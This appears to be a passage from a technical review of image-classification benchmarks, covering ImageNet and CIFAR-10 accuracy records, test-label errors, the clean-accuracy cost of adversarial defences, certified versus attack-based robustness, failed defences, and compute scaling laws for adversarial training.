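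The ImageNet record kept rising after 2022, though slowly. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a computer search to find a new rule for turning gradients into weight updates, and reached 91.1% with it. Later that year *OmniVec* (2023), a network trained on images, video, sound and text together, reached 92.4%. Its successor, *OmniVec2* (2025), may have gone further, but the paper gives 93.6% in one passage and 89.3% in another, so 92.4% is the safer figure for the record. Scale alone did not guarantee a record, since a convolutional network in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) reached 90.4% after about 110,000 processor-core hours of pre-training.

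| End of year | CIFAR-10, Bunzel's list | CIFAR-10, with missing results | ImageNet, Bunzel's list | ImageNet, with missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.57% | about 99% | 80.62% | not checked |
| 2019 | 99.37% | 99.37% | 87.54% | 87.54% |
| 2020 | 99.50% | 99.70% | 90.20% | 90.20% |
| 2022 | 99.50% | 99.70% | 91.00% | 91.00% |
| 2024 | 99.50% | 99.70% | 91.00% | 92.4% |

Ordinary models can improve even when the record is flat, and a harder version of the task can reveal that progress. Chen and colleagues' model beat the previous best by only 0.1 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Without that fine-tuning, it matched pictures to class names with 88.3% accuracy, two points above the previous best of 86.3%.

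### How label errors limit the clean scores

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for images whose labels differed from a trained model's predictions and showed each one to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Of the 275 suspect CIFAR-10 images, 54 had labels that failed this check. Those 54 images make up 0.54% of the test set.

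A model with the record clean accuracy of 99.50% gets 50 images wrong, about as many as the 54 whose labels are disputed. Not all of those labels are clearly wrong, since the workers reached no majority on 32 of them. The workers agreed on a different class for 18 images and rejected both the recorded label and the suggested replacement for the other four. A classifier that matched the workers' judgments on those 22 images could score at most 99.78%.

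EfficientNet-L2 gets only 30 images wrong, so it gives the recorded label on at least 24 of the 54 disputed images. Some of those labels may be right. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more often than small ones, so some of the final gains in accuracy may come from matching incorrect labels.

ImageNet's labels are far worse. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 2,916 of its 50,000 validation images (5.83%), though they checked only the images their method had flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set, marking every object from the 1,000 classes that stands out at first sight. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000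 classes.

By their count, the original label is valid for 43,964 images, or 87.9%. Someone who always named an object in the picture could therefore match the original labels at most 87.9% of the time. In practice they would score lower, because 15,279 of those images have at least two acceptable answers and the original labels allow only one. Picking among the acceptable answers at random would lower the score to about 73%.

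The best models score above 90% because they have learned how ImageNet's labels were chosen, including the mistakes. One example is EVA-02, the most accurate model in Volkov and colleagues' comparison. Of the 4,150 images that contain an ImageNet object but carry the wrong original label, EVA-02 gives a corrected label for about 1,400. Its overall scores imply that it gives the wrong original label for at least 1,370 more, roughly a third of the 4,150. Correcting the labels barely changes its accuracy on images with a valid class, from 91.33% to 91.38%.

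Models that learned less from ImageNet's labels gain much more from the correction. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a general chatbot model, rose from 76.40% to 82.36%, while EVA-02's fell from 90.13% to 90.04%. The new labels narrowed the gap between the two from almost 14 percentage points to under eight.

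*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels and found that recent models had begun to agree with them more often than the original labels did. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every apparent mistake that a model with three billion parameters made on a part of ImageNet that accepts several labels per picture. A panel of five decided that 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, were correct, unclear or due to a bad label, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were ones that a person would find obviously wrong. That is roughly 150 images, under 1% of those tested, so the usual ImageNet score of 89.5% greatly overstated how many real mistakes the model made.

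### The clean accuracy that defended models give up

Bunzel's VanillaBench benchmark measures how far the clean accuracy of defended models falls below that of ordinary ones. It covers 186 defended models from RobustBench and subtracts a reference score from each model's clean accuracy. The reference can be the best ordinary model, the median one, the median of the top ten, the best one available in the year the defended model appeared, or one with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the mean shortfall against three of these references, in percentage points.

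| Ranking | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Below the best ordinary model | Below the median ordinary model | Below a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

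According to one figure caption in the paper, every defended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy below 64%. The tables contradict this and match the RobustBench scores, so the caption must be wrong.

The right ordinary model to compare against depends on the question. A company choosing between the best ordinary model and a typical defended one would lose 12 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by picking the defended model, or about 1,200 of the 10,000 test images. Much of that gap is unrelated to the defence, because the best ordinary models are larger and have usually been trained on far more images. The matched comparison removes part of this difference and leaves a gap of 7.6 points. Using the best ordinary model of the same year instead of the all-time best barely changes the CIFAR-10 gap (11.92 points), because the clean record was already so high in 2019.

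Even the matched figure is rough, because for 94 models Bunzel found no ordinary score for the exact network and used a related one. For instance, the large WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 shortfall is 7.92 points, so these substitutions do not distort the average much there. They have a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where the shortfall drops from 17.47 points to 13.96 with exact matches only, though just ten models have one.

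Old training recipes also weaken the comparison, probably by making the loss in clean accuracy from defending a network look too small. Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10 is the 96.0% from 2016. Foret and colleagues got 97.8% from the same network with stronger image distortions and longer training, and 98.4% when they added SAM, all on the original 50,000 images. Compared with that 98.4%, a defended WideResNet-28-10 would look 2.4 points worse than it does in VanillaBench.

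The leaderboards' option to exclude models with extra training data leaves the best score unchanged on all three datasets, even though the CIFAR-100 record holder, EfficientNet-L2, was trained on ImageNet and a large private collection of photographs before CIFAR. Bunzel acknowledges that the leaderboards' marking of extra data is imperfect. Foret and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model without outside images reached 98.6%, which is a fairer comparison for defended models trained under the same restriction.

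The shortfall in clean accuracy also varies widely between models. On CIFAR-10 it is largest, at 54.77 points, for the small network trained so that its robustness could be proved. It is smallest, at 4.27 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a defended classifier with an undefended one. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 13 points below the best ordinary model.

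The gap in clean accuracy between defended and ordinary models has narrowed. Defended CIFAR-10 models published in 2019 averaged 86.99% clean accuracy, 12.4 points below that year's best ordinary model, and those from 2024 averaged 91.42%, 8.1 points below. On ImageNet the gap fell from 25.0 points to 13.7. Better data and larger networks raised both clean and robust accuracy. Closing the remaining gap is still an open research problem. In 2026 Wang, Ye and colleagues tried to narrow it in *Robust Alignment* by weakening the attacks on training images close to a decision boundary.

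### Points, errors and log-odds

Whether clean or robust accuracy improved faster depends partly on how one measures improvement. For a score that goes from a to b, both written as fractions, three common measures are:

$$\text{points} = 100\,(b-a)$$

$$\text{error factor} = \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

$$\text{log-odds gain} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose 31 points, from Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% to MeanSparse's uncorrected 75.28%. The error fell from 55.96% to 24.72%, a factor of 2.3. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.79 to 3.05, which raised the log-odds by 1.35, from −0.24 to 1.11. With the current leader's 73.71% as the endpoint, accuracy rises 30 points, the error falls by a factor of 2.1, and the log-odds rise by 1.27.

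Each measure gives more weight to a different part of the scale. A gain in percentage points is the share of extra images a model gets right, so a score near 100% can hardly rise. The error factor is how many times rarer mistakes become, so a rise from 99% to 99.5% is equal to one from 0% to 50%, since both halve the error. Log-odds lie in between, because the gain is the logarithm of the error factor plus the logarithm of b/a, the ratio of final to starting accuracy. The logarithm of b/a is almost zero for clean scores near 100%, but it accounts for about two fifths of the gain of 1.35.

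The next table applies all three to CIFAR-10. It uses the corrected clean records except in the first row, which uses Bunzel's 2018 figure to show its effect.

| Period (year-ends) | Score | Change | Points | Error factor | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | Clean, Bunzel's list | 93.57% to 99.50% | 5.9 | 12.9 | 2.62 |
| 2018 to 2024 | Clean, corrected | 99.0% to 99.70% | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.21 |
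| 2018 to 2024 | Robust | 44.04% to 73.71% | 29.7 | 2.1 | 1.27 |
| 2019 to 2024 | Clean, corrected | 99.37% to 99.70% | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 2019 to 2024 | Robust | 59.53% to 73.71% | 14.2 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 2020 to 2024 | Clean, corrected | 99.70% to 99.70% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2020 to 2024 | Robust | 65.87% to 73.71% | 7.8 | 1.3 | 0.37 |

Robust accuracy gained far more percentage points than clean accuracy from every starting year. Measured by error factor, clean accuracy improved more from both 2018 and 2019. In log-odds, the two improved almost equally from 2018, and clean accuracy improved slightly more from 2019. Using Bunzel's 2018 figure would make clean accuracy appear to have improved twice as much in log-odds and six times as much by error factor, but nearly all of that lead comes from one bad entry.

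The comparison from 2019 is also fragile. If the clean record is 99.50% instead of 99.70%, its error factor since 2019 drops from 2.1 to 1.3 and its log-odds gain from 0.75 to 0.23, which puts robust accuracy ahead on all three measures. The two records differ by only 20 test images, on a test with 54 disputed labels. Removing the 22 images whose labels the workers rejected would instead raise the clean error factor. If models were bound to get those images wrong, avoidable errors would have fallen from 41 to 8, a factor of five. When accuracy is this close to 100%, the error factor depends more on a few doubtful images than on progress in image recognition.

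From the end of 2020 onwards, the robust record on CIFAR-10 rose by almost eight points, which cut its error by a quarter, while the clean record did not change. Robust accuracy therefore improved more in both percentage points and relative error reduction, whereas the two measures had given different answers before then.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy improved faster on every measure and from both starting years, even with OmniVec's 92.4% as the clean record for 2024.

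| Period (year-ends) | Score | Change | Points | Error factor | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Clean | 87.54% to 92.4% | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| 2019 to 2024 | Robust | 29.22% to 71.0% | 41.8 | 2.4 | 1.78 |
| 2020 to 2024 | Clean | 90.20% to 92.4% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| 2020 to 2024 | Robust | 38.14% to 71.0% | 32.9 | 2.1 | 1.38 |

The robust accuracy record used here comes from AdvXL. Even with the leaderboard's best entry, 59.68%, in its place, robust accuracy has risen by 30 points since 2019, which cuts the error rate by a factor of 1.8 and raises the log-odds by 1.28. Clean accuracy improved less on all three measures. Labeling errors in ImageNet especially limit clean accuracy, so they may explain part of the difference.

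Robust accuracy can rise faster than clean accuracy and still be much lower. The same three measures can describe the gap between the two records at a given time.

| Dataset and year-end | Distance in points | Robust errors for each clean error | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | 55.0 | 56 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | 33.8 | 114 | 5.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 26.0 | 88 | 4.78 |
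| ImageNet, 2019 | 58.3 | 5.7 | 2.83 |
| ImageNet, 2024 | 21.4 | 3.8 | 1.60 |

On ImageNet, the records for clean and robust accuracy moved closer together by any measure. On CIFAR-10, the gap in percentage points halved between 2018 and 2024, but in log-odds it grew until 2020 and then shrank to almost its original size. The best ordinary model gets 30 of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images wrong, while the best defended model fails on 2,629 under attack, though some of those attacked images may no longer match their labels.

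## How far the robust figures can be trusted

The 73.71% robust accuracy of the best defended CIFAR-10 model is an upper bound, because an untried attack might break more images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. For any model, the scores stand in this order:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack} \le \text{clean accuracy}$$

### How wide the interval can be

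Interval bound propagation, a common proof method, replaces each pixel value with the whole range it may take within the budget. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each number inside the network could fall. The image counts as certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

These ranges are usually too wide because the calculation treats related numbers as if they were independent. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting that range from itself gives −0.2 to 0.2, even though x − x is always zero. The excess width builds up with each layer, so an image can fail certification even though it has no adversarial example within the budget.

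*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The first version had ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. The second was trained to give the same predictions on attacked images as the first gives on the originals, while keeping its interval bounds tight.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy |
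|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | between about 0% and 41.99% |
| For certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | between 35.84% and 36.69% |

For the second network, the attack and the proof leave fewer than one image in a hundred undecided. For the first, they leave almost the whole range of robust accuracy open, so nobody can prove which network is more robust. The "about 0%" is a rough estimate, because the proof program tried only the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each. It certified none of them, which would happen about 6% of the time even if it could certify a quarter of all images. The second network's narrow interval also came with a loss of 20 points in clean accuracy and five points in accuracy under attack.

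### The certified records

The highest published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 41.78%, from May 2023. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, reached it by adding ten million synthetic images to the training data for SortNet, an existing network design that had scored 40.39%. The resulting network's clean accuracy is 54.75%.

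SortNet belongs to a family of networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If no pixel value moves by more than ε, no class score can move by more than Lε. The leading score can fall by that much while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the answer is safe up to a budget of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{certified}} = \frac{\text{leading score} - \text{second score}}{2L}$$

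With L = 1 and a lead of 0.10, the certified budget is 0.05, or about 12.8/255, which is enough for the usual test. The calculation takes one ordinary run of the network, but it is hard to train a network that has a small L and still separates the classes by a wide margin.

The certified record has hardly changed since. In a June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, the best result at 8/255 is still SortNet's original 40.39%. Their own method gains only about half a point over plain interval training (35.84% against 35.28%). At the smaller budget of 2/255, the same comparison shows a gain of nine points, from 55.99% to 65.08%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz-based networks as the clear leaders at 8/255.

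The attack-based record, 73.71%, is 32 points above the certified one. In their October 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues give the attack-based figure as 74% and point out that it has no certificate. The gap shows how much of the reported robustness is supported only by the failure of known attacks. It does not measure the possible error in the attack-based figure, because the two records belong to different networks with different training.

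The latest certified results on ImageNet date from January 2026. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with two billion parameters and certified 41.2% of images against changes with an l2 norm of up to 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. For an l2 norm of up to 1, they certified 22.4%, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. These results are real progress since 2023, when Altstidl and colleagues described such guarantees on ImageNet as close to random guessing.

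Neither figure is comparable with AdvXL's 71.0% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Changing all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture by the same amount gives an l2 norm 388 times that amount. An l2 guarantee of 1 therefore covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.66/255, a sixth of the usual budget, and the guarantee of 36/255 covers far less.

Certificates can also be wrong if the software that issues them has errors. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared a model robust on 98.42% of images of handwritten digits, although attacks found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance. Some programs estimate the Lipschitz constant by approaching the true value from below. If such a program stops early, its estimate is too small and the certified budget is too large.

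### The failed defences of 2018 to 2020

Many early defences scored well because their gradients gave an attack no useful direction, even though adversarial examples existed close to the original images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such gradients "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on them.

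Croce and Hein (2020) tested over 50 defended models with AutoAttack. According to *AUTO-ART*, Talluri's 2026 survey of how researchers test robustness, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. For one defence from 2020, they measured 1.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 71.22% originally reported.

By 2020 many researchers knew that they should try adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence in question. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although most of the defences' makers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They chose these defences as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it shows that a good-faith attempt at an adaptive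 attack did not guarantee a reliable score.

These re-evaluations ruled out most approaches other than adversarial training. Anyone has been able to download and attack Mądry and colleagues' model for years, but its robust accuracy has fallen less than two points since their own strongest test. TRADES has lost 3.5 points. Scores for adversarially trained models have been somewhat too high, but none of the main record holders has had a drastic drop.

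### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) seemed to break the pattern. The paper reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding a little adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records on both datasets. The developers estimated that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute than its rivals.

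The network receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from the constant small movements of the human eye. The network also makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers. They had noticed that an attack which changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the earlier layers' predictions at "dog". A voting rule adapted from auctions then combines the predictions so that no single overconfident one can determine the result.

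When the defence's makers altered a picture to push the model towards a class, the changes often looked like that class to a person. This resemblance, also seen in earlier robust models, was further evidence for the defence because it suggested that the attack was working properly and that the model relied on features people use.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the models from the public code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, repeating each test ten times.

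| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Strongest adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The re-evaluation used only known techniques. Existing checks would also have exposed the weakness of the original evaluation. One check modifies a model so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then tests whether the evaluation finds it. The original evaluation found it only 60% of the time.

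The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious error. It reported a robust accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded the limit on how much it could change each picture. The program ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit in each round to changes from the already altered picture rather than from the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The testers acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

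In the note that exposed the error, Fort also reported a preliminary test in which a stronger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the budget properly enforced. Outsiders have not tested the 72% and 78% models, because their makers had not released them when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did their work. RobustBench would not have accepted any of these models, because its rules exclude defences with a random element.

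### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Diffusion-based purification processes the image before it reaches the classifier. It adds noise, which should mask the attacker's alteration, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. An ordinary classifier can then label the result. The approach was attractive because it needs no adversarial training and should in principle work against new attacks.

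Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this robustness collapses when tested correctly. Earlier evaluations miscalculated gradients and often ran the random cleaning step only once per picture. Versions that clean each picture several times and take a majority vote also failed. A separate testing framework, DiffHammer, led to the same conclusion.

The number of runs matters for any defence with a random element. If a model labels an attacked picture correctly nine times out of ten, a single trial will usually count the picture as robust. But an attacker who can submit it ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how many attempts the threat model allows, and papers on purification did not always make this clear.

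### Other attacks and other kinds of change

Every score on the main CIFAR-10 list comes from AutoAttack or a later attack on the same model, so researchers may have come to favour methods that do well against AutoAttack specifically. Some evidence supports this. Stronger tests cut MeanSparse's AutoAttack score by 2.2 points and a 2021 model's by seven. Talluri cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that TRADES can obscure gradients under certain training settings. The second finding matters more here because many of the leading models use a TRADES-style loss.

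Large corrections to robust accuracy have mostly involved defences that add an unusual operation to the network. A plain adversarially trained classifier gives AutoAttack usable gradients, so a correction of a few points seems more likely for such models than one of tens of points.

Scores depend much more on the kind and size of the change. One network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for l2 changes of up to 36/255. Under l-infinity attacks at 2/255, its accuracy is 68.8%, slightly higher than that of networks built for that norm. At 8/255 its accuracy falls to 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for a network trained for l-infinity certificates. Much of that fall comes from the size of the attack. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives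 an l2 norm of 1.74, about 12 times the network's certified limit.

Robustness can partly carry over between norms. AdvXL, for example, set ImageNet records under l2 and l1 limits as well as l-infinity. Robustness carries over poorly to other kinds of change. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 leaderboard by Dai and colleagues, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across the attacks had improved, but when the attacker could choose the most harmful of the 180 combinations, every model did worse than random guessing.

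A program that always answers "cat" would score 10% on a ten-class test under any attack, so 10% is a very low result. The test is harsh because its strongest settings go well beyond what most of the models were trained for. Talluri's own test of leading CIFAR-10 models gave a milder result, with average robustness over several kinds of change 23.5 points higher than robustness to the worst of them. Both results mean that the 73.71% figure measures resistance to one kind of small change, and that a real attacker with more freedom would succeed more often.

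### The record as the papers claimed it

A curve drawn from the papers' own claims would rise slightly faster over the whole period and have a different shape. The claimed figures below come from Mądry and colleagues, the 2020 defence whose robust accuracy AutoAttack later cut to 1.35%, and the "Ensemble everything everywhere" model with adversarial training. Other papers may have claimed more by 2020, so the middle figure is a minimum for the highest claim by then.

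| End of year | Claimed | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | at least 71.2% | 65.87% |
| 2024 | about 78% | 73.71% |

From 2017 to 2024, claimed robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points a year and re-tested accuracy by 4.2. The claims rose faster than the re-tested scores up to 2020 (at least 8.5 points a year, compared with 7.3) and more slowly after that (at most 1.7, compared with 2.0). Anyone who believed the papers would have expected the problem to be nearly solved in 2020 and then seen less progress than there really was.

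Among the models that held the record, the overstatement was only a few points in both early and late years, so it barely affects the slope. The remaining bias probably favours the recent models, because attackers have had nine years to work on Mądry and colleagues' network and only two to work on Bartoldson and colleagues'. If the newer score falls by two points, the average rise since 2017 will drop from 4.2 to 4.0 points a year.

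## Scaling experiments and what compute buys

Adversarial training needs several times as much computation as ordinary training. Computation is usually measured in training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. The best defended CIFAR-10 model took about 1.4 × 10²¹. Two studies have estimated how much more computation would improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both estimates were discouraging. On ImageNet, however, a much larger training run raised the record by more than 11 points.

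### The cost of a training step

A forward pass is one run of the network from image to answer. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes: one for the prediction and two for the backward pass, which calculates how each weight affects the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts compute the same way for adversarial training with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss.

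| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the unaltered image, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a prediction and a gradient for the pixels | 20 |
| Predictions for the unaltered and attacked images, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, over both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total compute is nine times that of an ordinary training step. Each attack step takes two passes instead of three because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights.

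Adversarial training takes more compute when the attack has more steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early ImageNet project with a 30-step attack used 31 times as much compute as ordinary training, while a single-step attack only doubles it. These multiples assume that an attack step takes as much compute as a whole training step. By the count in the table, the 30-step attack would take about 21 times as much as ordinary training. Even at that lower multiple, only a few teams could train robust ImageNet models.

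Robust models also benefit from unusually long training when they have enough images. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic images for 2,400 epochs. Its robust accuracy peaked at epoch 2,358 and was only 0.01 points lower at the end, so it showed almost none of the overfitting that reduces robust accuracy in long runs on the original images.

### A power law with a tiny exponent

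In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues used more than ten thousand GPU hours to train 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with between 36 million and 266 million parameters (adjustable weights) each. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps (from one to ten) and the length of training (100 or 400 epochs). Some runs also used a million synthetic images.

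They divided the range of training costs into 19 bins, took the run with the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the best runs. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

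The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%. The later record of 73.71% is higher by a factor of 1.226, and under the law, reaching it would require increasing compute by a factor of 1.226^100, or nearly nine orders of magnitude. But the published exponent has only one significant digit, so the fitted value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the required increase between about 6 and 18 orders of magnitude.

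| Exponent | Accuracy after ten times the compute | Compute needed to go from 60.14% to 73.71% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.012 times as high | about 10^17.7 times as much |
| 0.010 | 1.023 times as high | about 10^8.8 times as much |
| 0.015 | 1.035 times as high | about 10^5.9 times as much |

The actual record took far less compute than this. In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' most compute-intensive runs, a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with a ten-step attack and scored 59.92%. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by Bartoldson and colleagues' method of counting. The 2024 record therefore took about 34 times as much compute as this run, for which the power law predicts 62%. Even an exponent of 0.015 gives only 63%, so rounding in the exponent does not explain the error.

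The law's main omission is that it has no term for the number or quality of training images. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, whereas the 2024 record used 300 million from better generators. The law therefore mostly describes the effect of putting more compute into larger networks, more attack steps or longer training with nearly the same data. It also has no upper limit, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%.

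Their own results already pointed to the importance of data. They trained a second model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings, and it relied most on the use of synthetic images, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference without synthetic images but mattered less with them, while network size mattered more. Accuracy also rose faster with compute when the training set included synthetic images.

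The run that reached 59.92% robust accuracy was an attempt to reproduce a published model that reached 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues compared their code and settings with the original but did not find the cause of the difference. Under their power law, gaining those 3.7 points would take nearly 400 times as much compute, while their experiments spanned only a hundredfold range. Small details of the training recipe could therefore easily hide or distort the effect of compute.

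### A formula with terms for size, data and image quality

To separate these factors, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images each. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so a longer run meant more data. The two projects shared an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, so they were not entirely independent.

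They also varied the quality of the images. A diffusion model that removes noise in only five or six steps makes worse images than one that takes twenty. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match exactly. The seven sets of images had FIDs ranging from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best).

With N as the number of parameters and D as the number of training images, the main fitted formula is

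$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The loss is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so no amount of compute can reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a straight line converts loss to accuracy well (R² of 0.98):

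$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times \text{loss}$$

The record model, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. For this model, the formula uses an FID of 1.65.

| Term | Loss | Can more compute reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 0.059 | yes |
| Number of images | 0.075 | yes |
| Floor set by image quality | 0.561 | no |
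| Total | 0.695 | |

A loss of 0.695 corresponds to roughly 73.6% accuracy under this PGD attack, which tends to give scores about one point higher than AutoAttack does. The model's AutoAttack score of 73.71% is therefore slightly better than predicted. One reason may be that its training data included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

The floor accounts for about four fifths of the loss. Removing the other two terms completely would add only ten points, for a limit of about 84% with images of this quality. Perfect images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%. With images generated in six steps (FID of 14.26), the limit would be about 70%, so even unlimited compute would not match the current record. Bartoldson and colleagues left those images out when fitting the formula, and it still predicted the losses well.

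### The best use of a fixed budget

Training one of these networks with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs. The usual figure for language models is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens. Part of the difference comes from the attack, but most comes from convolutional networks applying each weight at many positions in the image. The record model has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, which works out to 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

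Training compute depends on the product of N and D, so researchers with a fixed compute budget have to choose between a larger network and more images. The two exponents in the formula are nearly equal, so it is best to increase both at about the same rate, much as researchers had already found for language models. By this standard, the earlier record model by Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

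Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters to the earlier model's 267 million. With the same compute budget, the smaller network could process more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model, and needs about a third as much compute to run. Another of their models reached 71.7% by training only on synthetic images, without using any real CIFAR-10 images directly.

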